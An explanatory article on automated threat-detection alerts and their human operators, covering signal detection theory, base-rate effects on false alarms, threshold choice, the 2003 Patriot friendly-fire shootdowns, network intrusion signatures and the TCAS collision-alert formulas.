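# Automated Threat Detection in Ambiguous Settings and the People Who Act on Its Alerts

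## What can an automated alert get wrong, and why are so many alerts false?

Automated threat detection uses sensors and software to warn people of possible danger. Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft on a converging path. Warships, air traffic control centres, airport checkpoints, hospitals and company computer networks have similar systems. In most of them, the software sounds an alert and a person decides what to do. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, described that person as an alerted monitor, someone who supervises a flight deck or a power plant with the help of a subsystem that checks conditions against what is normal.

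Engineers ask how well a detection system separates threats from harmless things. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask what a pilot or a guard does after the tenth alert of the day, or when no alert comes. Both problems are worst in ambiguous settings, where threats and harmless things produce overlapping measurements. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can leave the same log-in record as the employee whose password it is.

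### From sensor to operator

An alert is the result of several steps. A sensor records data, such as the delay of a radar echo, the X-ray absorption of an object in a suitcase, or the entries in a computer's log. A classifier, a program that labels objects, turns the data into a label or a score. The system alerts the operator when the score reaches a threshold, which sets how much evidence an alert requires. An alert that also recommends an action is called an advisory. Errors at one step carry into the next, so a faulty sensor can make a good classifier produce the wrong output.

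Developers build classifiers in two ways. In a rule-based classifier, people write the conditions. For example, *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) cites United States air traffic regulations, under which two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A program can check that condition against radar tracks without any training.

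Developers build a learned classifier by collecting examples and running a fitting procedure, which adjusts the program's decision boundary until it separates the examples well. They don't write the condition for an alert themselves. Computer security had both written and learned conditions early on. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes signature detection from anomaly detection. In signature detection, analysts describe bad behaviour in advance. Early anomaly detection systems built a profile of each user's normal behaviour and treated departures from it as suspect. Signatures have trouble with attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch those, but a patient attacker can train one to accept the attacker's activity as normal.

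A system of either kind may do any of four jobs, which people often lump together as "detection". For a warship's radar, detecting an object means establishing that an echo comes from a real object and not from the sea. Identifying it means telling an airliner from an attacking aircraft. Locating it means getting its position right, and predicting means working out where it will be in a few minutes or what its pilot intends. A system that does one of these jobs well may still fail at another. For example, it can track an aircraft's position to within metres and still label the aircraft wrongly.

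*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper for managers of United States defence and homeland security programmes, warns that "threat detection system" is often a misnomer for a system that classifies. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) defines a miscue as an alert that points to the wrong place while the real target is elsewhere in the image. If the software frames a harmless bottle and a knife lies at the other end of the bag, the alert will still count as a success if it is scored only on whether the bag contained a threat. Alerts that rely on prediction also face uncertainty that no sensor can remove. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) notes that a longer look-ahead gives pilots more time to plan but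 makes the future paths of the aircraft less certain, and so the alerts less reliable.

### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for this. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers pick radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon extended it to human perception. One advantage, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, is that the same measures apply to a machine, a person, or the two working together.

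The theory assumes that a threat is either present or absent and that the detector either issues an alert or does not. When a threat is present, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. When no threat is present, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection. Two numbers are enough to describe the detector's performance. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that do. The miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate.

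Errors arise because measurements scatter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* entry gives the example of weighing a 20-gram mass many times on a balance. The readings form a bell-shaped curve around 20 grams, with a typical spread (the standard deviation) of 0.2 grams. Threat scores also scatter, partly because of sensor noise and partly because aircraft, bags and log-ins differ from one another. The scores of harmless objects form one curve, and the scores of threats form another further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the same score could come from a harmless object or a threat.

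*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the simplest version of the model, in which both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′, is then the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the detector is useless. As d′ increases, the curves overlap less.

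The threshold is a vertical line drawn across both curves. Threats to the right of it are hits and threats to the left are misses, while any harmless object to the right is a false alarm. Sliding the line to the left catches more threats, but it also takes in more of the harmless curve. For a detector with d′ = 2, the model gives these figures:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | Threats missed | Harmless objects that set off an alert |
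|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% |

No row has zero for both kinds of error, and adding rows would not produce one, because the tails of the curves never reach zero. Only a larger d′, from a better sensor or classifier, lowers both kinds of error together.

Wickens and Colcombe built this trade-off between misses and false alarms into a simulated cockpit display that warned student pilots of traffic conflicts. At a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms on 34 harmless passes. Lowering the threshold cut the misses to 4 but raised the false alarms to 16, so the total stayed at 20 errors.

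A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Every curve starts at 0% for both rates, where the detector never sounds, and ends at 100% for both, where it always sounds. Axelsson observes that a device sounding at random can reach any point on the straight line between those ends, so a detector is worth having only if its curve runs above the line.

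Treating threats as either present or absent is a simplification. A controller may see two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart as urgent when many others are climbing and descending nearby, but hardly react to two aircraft 6 miles apart in level cruise, even though the legal minimum is 5 miles in both cases. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore propose giving each event a degree of threat between 0 and 1, from which they compute fractional hits and misses. They concede that the choice of function for converting miles into a degree of threat can look arbitrary.

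A system that uses a fixed definition of a threat produces nuisance alerts when that definition conflicts with the operator's judgement. These alerts are correct by the system's rule but tell the operator nothing useful. In a study of collision warnings, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish them from false alarms. They define a false alarm as a random activation that the driver cannot interpret, and an unnecessary alarm as one that sounds in a situation the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not. A better sensor will reduce random activations, but even a perfect one would not reduce nuisance alerts, because the fault lies in the rule. Nuisance alerts can be very common. Stanton and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1983 study of industrial process control in which only 7% of alarms led the operator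 to do anything.

### Why most alerts are false when threats are rare

Hit rates and false-alarm rates come from tests in which the experimenter already knows which objects are threats. An operator responding to an alert does not know whether the object is a threat, so the useful number is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. This value depends on the base rate (the share of all examined cases that are real threats), which is not a property of the detector.

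Bayes' rule, the theorem that relates a conditional probability to its reverse, connects these quantities. Write p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Of N objects, pN are threats, and hpN of those set off an alert. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and f(1 − p)N of those set off an alert as well. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

positive predictive value = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

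Suppose one object in 10,000 is a threat, and a detector catches 99% of threats and falsely flags 1% of harmless objects. Among 10,000 objects, the one threat will almost certainly set off an alert, but so will about 100 harmless objects. The operator receives about 101 alerts, only one of which is true. Axelsson works through the same figures for a medical test and admits the answer surprised him too. Overlooking the base rate, which here is the one in 10,000 objects that is a threat, is called the base-rate fallacy.

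Even a perfect hit rate would raise the positive predictive value only from 0.98% to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be true, the share of cases that produce true alerts, hp, must equal the share that produce false ones, f(1 − p). With the figures above, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its original value.

Raising the threshold can bring the false-alarm rate down that far, but the detector then misses more real threats. In the equal-width model, a detector with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of about 4.7. Raising its threshold until false alarms fall to 0.01% lowers the hit rate to about 82%. Keeping the hit rate at 99% with that few false alarms would require a d′ of about 6.

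By the same arithmetic, the detector is right much more often when it gives no alert. An object that passes without one has only about one chance in a million of being a threat. That figure is low partly because threats are rare. The chance was one in 10,000 before screening, so a detector that never gave an alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

Cazares uses these numbers to explain why developers and operators disagree about the same equipment. Her imaginary cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a threat. It raises an alert for 90 of the threats and 500 of the harmless items. The developer is pleased that it detects 90% of threats and gives false alarms on 5% of harmless items, but the operator sees 590 alerts, of which 15% are true. Cazares does not think managers should discard such a scanner, since it can still pick out the items that deserve a second, more expensive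 check.

A base rate of 1% is also a favourable assumption. According to Huegli and colleagues, current explosives detectors for cabin baggage catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags. If one bag in a million held a bomb, only about one alert in 67,000 would be true, even with a 90% hit rate and a 6% false alarm rate.

The phrase "false alarm rate" has at least three meanings in this literature. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless events that set off an alert. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm* (2023), a study of security analysts, uses it for the share of alarms that are false. In the example of one threat in 10,000, the rate is 1% in Axelsson's sense and 99% in the study's sense. The third meaning is the number of false alarms per hour or per kilometre. This suits a detector that scans continuously, because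 an hour of radar does not divide naturally into harmless objects that can be counted.

### Two applications: computer networks and cars

Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection, the search for attackers inside a computer system. He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer. The computers produce about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in 10 records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

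At that base rate, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alerts would be true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be true even if the detector never missed an intrusion, because the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise an attack.

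He compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, and he estimated that only between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alerts would be true. A few came close to the target, including the best signature-based system in an evaluation for the United States military and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, trained on the calls that programs make to the operating system. Axelsson was cautious about both. The military evaluation used simulated background traffic, and he suspected that this traffic did not vary enough to trigger the false alarms that a live network would.

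He states most of the calculation's assumptions himself. The base rate is a guess (he calls his probabilities "subjective"), and the calculation holds it constant. It also treats all intrusions as equally hard to detect and fixes the unit of analysis at 10 records. The choice of unit can change the result considerably. The imaginary site has about two dozen users. If the two daily intrusions fell on two different accounts, one account in 12 would contain an attack on any given day. A system that judged each account once a day could then have a 1% false alarm rate and a 70% detection rate and still be right in about six alerts out of seven, but its alerts would arrive up to a day late.

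The weakest step in Axelsson's argument is his assumption that an officer would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. He drew on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, since no one had yet run such experiments in intrusion detection. He acknowledges that at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer would see roughly one false alarm a day, which is few enough to investigate in full. His arithmetic does not depend on the assumption, but experiments are needed to find out how low a positive predictive value people can work with. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to the argument two decades later and still found relatively high numbers of false positives among detectors that do not use signatures. They want researchers to study those errors as closely as they study successful detections.

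*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) had made a similar case about cars. Cheap and reliable radar was available by then, as were accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. The paper argued that collisions are so rare that the probability of one can still be quite low after a warning has sounded (the posterior probability). Suppose, for illustration, that one close approach in 100,000 would end in a crash. A system that warned of 99.9% of those crashes and gave false alarms on only 0.1% of the other approaches, far better than the baggage scanners, would be right about once in 100 warnings.

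That calculation also needs a known base rate, which is harder to establish on a road than in a log file. Someone has to decide what counts as one occasion when a collision could have happened, and the rate changes with the weather, the traffic and the driver. It also changes with the warning, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the collision. The record then shows an alert followed by no collision, which an analyst could easily count as a false alert.

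Both analyses also hold only if the base rate stays constant. If threats became ten times as common in the one-in-10,000 example, the positive predictive value would rise from 1% to 9% without any change in the detector. If the threat is a person who chooses when to attack, the average rate over a quiet year may be a poor guide to the risk on a particular night.

### Where designers put the threshold

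Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use and neglect automation, trace many false alarms to designers who balanced them against misses without considering the base rate. A simple rule does take it into account. Suppose that correct outcomes cost nothing. For an object with a given score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the threat curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless curve, or how many times more probable the score is if the object is a threat. Sounding an alert has an expected cost equal to the probability that the object is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost equal to the probability that it is a threat times the cost of a miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

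likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Douer and Meyer give a more general form that also assigns values to correct responses. The threshold rises when threats are rare and falls when misses are much worse than false alarms. If one object in 10,000 is a threat and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must favour a threat by 9,999 to 1 before an alert is worthwhile. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, about 10 to 1 is enough.

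Equivalently, the rule is to sound the alert whenever the probability of a threat exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, that probability is one in 1,001, so a designer who believes in that ratio should accept alerts that are almost certainly false. For the detector with a d′ of 4.7, the threshold that minimizes expected harm gives about 97% hits and 0.24% false alarms, and roughly one alert in 26 is true. An operator would be wrong to take the other 25 as a sign of bad engineering.

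Wickens and Colcombe report that designers typically set alert thresholds low to guard against misses, which they assume to be the more serious error, and that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic conflict alert systems may be false. At an airport checkpoint, for example, a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, whereas a false alarm causes a delay of a few minutes.

However, the rule treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed. An operator who receives many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, including true ones, so each false alarm can add to the risk of a later miss. Sorkin and Woods analysed the machine and its human monitor as a single system of two detectors. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of the result, the pair may outperform the unaided human only when the machine's false-alarm rate is relatively low. A threshold that is optimal for the machine alone can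 therefore be too low for the machine and its operator together.

How far the thresholds are too low is an empirical question, and not all the evidence supports raising them. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots judged conflicts more accurately with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with a neutral one. But more than half of the events in that simulation were real conflicts, a far higher base rate than any pilot meets in service.

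## Why can written rules not cover every threat?

Moving a threshold only trades misses for false alarms, so reducing both takes a better sensor or a better classifier. Improving a rule-based classifier means writing better conditions, which people have to think of in advance.

### How a rule-based classifier reaches a label

A rule-based classifier takes measured features, such as speed and height, and compares them with written conditions. It also needs an order of precedence, which settles the label when several conditions apply, and a default label for objects that meet none of them. A much simplified classifier for an air defence battery might look like this:

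1. If the object answers a radio query with the right code, label it a friend.
2. If it is flying inside a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, label it a friend.
3. If it is fast, descending and heading for the battery, label it a missile.
4. Otherwise, label it unknown.

The program works down the list and stops at the first condition the object meets. The query in the first line is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

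The third condition is broad enough to also fit a friendly jet descending towards a runway behind the battery. Raising the minimum speed until no jet meets it would avoid this, but a slower missile would then pass as unknown. This is the earlier trade-off between false alarms and misses, with several thresholds instead of one.

Missing data cause a different error. An enemy missile never answers the query, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power. The program records "no reply" in both cases and moves on to the next line. If the friendly aircraft is outside the corridor and descending towards the battery, the program labels it "missile", although nobody decided that a broken transponder makes an aircraft hostile. If the fourth line used a less cautious default, such as "hostile", even a silent aircraft in level flight would become a target.

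Exceptions can also interfere with one another. The corridor in the second line is an exception to the third, meant to protect returning aircraft. With the lines in this order, a missile that flies along the corridor gets the label "friend", so an enemy who learns about the corridor can send an attack down it. In the reverse order, a friendly aircraft descending through the corridor gets the label "missile". Each new exception has to work with every combination of the existing conditions, and twenty yes-or-no conditions allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million.

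The computer scientist John McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. A rule about the world holds only if nothing unusual interferes, and nobody can list in advance everything that might. In one of his examples, a rowing boat will get you across a river provided that it has oars, the oars are unbroken and fit the rowlocks, the boat does not leak, and so on without end. McCarthy proposed that a program should assume nothing unusual applies until it has information to the contrary, and then withdraw its conclusion. This lets the program act, but it is less useful in air defence, because the battery may have fired before the information arrives.

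Some rules hardly have this problem. In air traffic control, two aircraft are in conflict when they are within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. This rule has no hidden exceptions because the distances define a conflict, so a program with accurate positions will apply it correctly every time. Speed and height, however, are only signs that an object is a missile, because other objects can fly at the same speed and height.

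### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States Army's Patriot air defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a crew. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory to tell aircraft from various types of missile, then display the result as an icon on the crew's screen.

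Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the Army for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is full of other traffic. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

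In Iraq, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

#### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in official accounts), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the missile struck, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

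The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. It was the Tornado, which had met the criteria for that label as it started to descend. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the accident, Scott McCarthy (2013) suggests they were not tighter because the Army places Patriot batteries all over the world, so the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight paths.

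The battery also queried the Tornado and received no reply. Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, Mode 4, which was encrypted, and Mode 1, which was not. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. It concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1 as a second check because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment.

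The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a transponder that was not working if they had had a wider picture of the air traffic around them. As Scott McCarthy writes, the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

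According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. Neither explains when the interval begins, so the figures may measure different things. The Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not the specific threats in Iraq or how to recognize false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have given it a different label.

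#### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the former Pentagon testing chief Philip Coyle defended the pilot. Coyle thought the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking him, but may have mistaken it for an Iraqi one. If so, the pilot was in much the same position as the Tornado's attackers, with a signal that could have come from either side and little time to find out which.

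On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. By Hawley's account, radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the engagement at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the target's expected position, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18.

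U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, published a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the aircraft for a missile. In this account, each site's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre then deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles.

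In both accounts, the computers or their operators reported a missile where there was none. The second battery's report could confirm the first only if the two radars' errors were independent. Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in MIT Technology Review that neighbouring Patriot batteries had picked up each other's radar signals and so generated false targets. If he was right, a single fault could have produced both reports, and a tighter definition of a ballistic missile would not necessarily have helped, because the classifier would have been applying it to false measurements.

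### Where the investigators placed the cause

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failure of its transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor, along with the classification criteria, the training, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the transponder, the planning of routes through the airspace and misleading instructions to aircrew. It did not rank these factors.

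The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the United States Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. Its public summary lists three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share what they knew about the aircraft around them. Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The summary does not single out the anti-radiation missile criteria, which the RAF board listed first.

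The low base rate of missiles explains much of this. Patriot crews shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties, yet friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets (18%) that American batteries engaged. The base rate also limits what a missing IFF reply can prove. Suppose that friendly aircraft failed to answer one query in 100 and missiles never answered. A missile would then be 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to stay silent. But with 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, 40 out of 41 silent objects would still be friendly aircraft.

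In 2004, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory to explain what the general called an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. Hawley and his colleagues read the boards' documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They found that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects. Developers had not fully corrected the fault, and crews had not learned about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. It drilled them in set routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence, but he warns against blaming the crews too much, since they had done what the Army taught them.

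These explanations are compatible. According to the RAF board's findings, a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and tighter criteria or a short delay probably would have too. The disagreement matters more for prevention, because Hawley's argument implies that even if the RAF repairs transponders and the Army rewrites its criteria, another unforeseen case will follow, and a crew will need enough skill to recognise it.

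An operational test in 2006 gives him some support. By then the Army had revised Patriot's software to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq, yet Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. But the crews in that test had not reached the required standard, so its results cannot separate the effects of the software and the training. Hawley was also not neutral, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

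Immediately after the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force took a much blunter approach and withdrew the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That removed the risk of another mistaken self-defence launch, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. He thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

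Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause, so the incident is not yet evidence about classification rules.

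### Signatures for network attacks

Network security analysts can measure the effect of changing a rule because they have millions of alerts to study, whereas air defence investigators have only a few accidents. Many security teams use Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with rules called signatures. Each signature specifies a protocol, a direction of traffic and the text to look for. A signature can also limit how often Suricata repeats an alert.

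As an invented example, suppose that a company's web server has a faulty download page. The page is meant to send visitors public documents. If the file name in the web address begins with "../", an instruction to leave the current folder, the server sends private files as well. An analyst could write the signature in several ways:

| Version | Alert if the web address contains | Unwanted alerts | Attacks missed |
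|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "/download?file=../" | Failed attempts, including those on servers without the fault | Requests with another term between "download?" and "file" |
| Broader | "../" anywhere | Failed attempts, and ordinary software that writes addresses this way | Few |
| Narrower | "/download?file=../payroll.xls", and the server sends the file | Very few | Theft of any other file |

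Real signatures have the same weaknesses. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules at a commercial security operations centre, which monitors other organisations' networks for a fee. One rule flagged every request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web application product. Most of its false alarms concerned computers that did not run ColdFusion. Even on a computer that did, the alert did not show whether the visitor had got in. The rule was also too narrow, because it covered only one of several addresses attackers could use.

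Another rule looked for the default name that programs written in the Go language send when they request a web page. Some malware uses that name, but so does a lot of legitimate software. The researchers suggested an exception for one legitimate product, based on a line of text that only its requests contain. They also noted that an attacker who knows about such an exception, and controls the feature it depends on, can use it to escape detection. Here, malware would only have to add the same line to its requests.

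Their data covered two of the centre's clients, a large educational institution and an IT company, over 390 days. The rules produced about 30 million alerts, and analysts reported 42 incidents, roughly one for every 700,000 alerts. The centre treated about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules as background information only, so analysts did not have to investigate every alert. Of the remaining rules, only 791 triggered, and about 80% of those averaged less than one alert a day. A small number of rules produced most of the unnecessary work.

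To find out why, the researchers compared 182 rules in six groups, each aimed at a similar kind of attack, and estimated how each design choice affected the number of unnecessary alerts per day:

- **Direct evidence or a proxy.** Some rules detect the attack itself, while others detect something that tends to accompany it, such as a program's name. In a group of 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software, using direct evidence cut the expected number from 0.51 to about 0.10 a day.
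- **Success or mere attempt.** Among nine rules for attacks on a widely exploited fault in Log4j, a piece of logging software, those that checked whether the attack had succeeded produced 36% fewer false positives.
- **Limits on repetition.** In the same nine rules, limiting repeated alerts cut the number by 99%.
- **General or specific patterns.** Rules with a more general pattern, meant to catch variants of an attack, produced significantly more unnecessary alerts in three of the six groups.

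The last finding measures the trade-off between broad and narrow rules. The study found no significant effect from exceptions, but only eight of the 182 rules had any, which is too few to show that exceptions do not work. The Log4j figures also come from a very small group.

In a second test, one of the centre's analysts rewrote its noisiest rules on these principles. Over 27 days on live networks, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts. On a standard set of recorded attacks from 2017, they still detected every type of successful attack the originals had, but no longer reported a failed attempt to guess passwords or scans that found nothing to exploit. The new rules are an improvement, but the recordings cannot show how they would cope with attacks that nobody had recorded, and the live test did not measure how many attacks they missed.

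Much of the gain also came from the centre's decision to count an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. An analyst who wants early warning of an attacker's interest would find some of the discarded alerts useful.

### What rules do well

When a written rule fails, people can read it and find exactly what went wrong. The RAF board could see that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and recommend narrower ones. The security researchers could see that the ColdFusion rule never checked the server's reply, and a few extra lines fixed it. An engineer can also run the old and new versions of a rule on the same traffic and compare the results. But someone has to act on the test results, and in Patriot's case the crews were not told about the known misclassifications and the software was not fully corrected.

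Rules also work well when a threat has features that are hard to change and that harmless objects seldom share. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. On computer networks, such a feature is often an internet domain that only malware contacts. At the centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied, signatures for these domains helped detect 32 of the 42 incidents, although this partly reflects where the centre had placed its sensors.

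A good rule can stay useful for years. One signature, last updated in 2014, detects the random-seeming domain names generated by Zeus, a family of malware. It matches the structure of the names instead of a fixed list, and it raises an alert only after several suspicious queries. It produced hardly any false alarms and caught an infection by a different program that used a similar trick. Rules that nobody had updated for more than two years were the only ones to detect 10 of the 42 incidents.

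Another four incidents triggered only rules that were no more than a week old. If the attacks had come two weeks earlier, the centre would probably have had no rule to match them.

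## How do aircraft and control-tower collision alerts decide when to sound?

A collision alert depends on a prediction, because either pilot may turn or level off in the next few seconds. Its designers have to decide how to make that prediction, and how close and how likely a collision must be before the alert sounds.

In the United States, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the pilots, and control towers run a program on radar data that warns the controller. Both systems sounded before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how the systems work and why they did not prevent the collision.

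### How TCAS II reaches an alert

Between 1967 and 1987, the NTSB made 116 recommendations on midair collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. In 1989, three years after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, the FAA issued a rule requiring large airliners to carry TCAS. They now use the second version, TCAS II.

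TCAS II works independently of controllers and their radar. About once a second, it sends a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. The antenna also measures bearing, but too roughly to show which way the other aircraft is heading.

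The software then estimates how long the two aircraft have before their closest approach:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

A threshold in seconds works better than one in miles because aircraft the same distance apart can be closing at very different speeds. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots have 30 seconds before they would meet, while two jets closing head-on at 900 knots from that distance have only 12.

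The formula fails when aircraft close slowly. Suppose two aircraft fly almost side by side, half a mile apart, and drift together at 20 knots. The formula gives them 90 seconds, but if one of them turned 30 degrees towards the other at 250 knots, it could cross the gap in about 15. TCAS II therefore adds a distance threshold, d, and calculates a modified time:

modified time = (distance² − d²) / (distance × closing speed)

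With d at 0.3 nautical miles, the pair closing at 360 knots still have just under 30 seconds. The slow pair's time falls to 17 seconds when they are 0.35 miles apart, compared with 63 under the simple formula, and to zero at 0.3 miles. The software applies a similar test to height, so an aircraft passing far above or below does not set off an alert.

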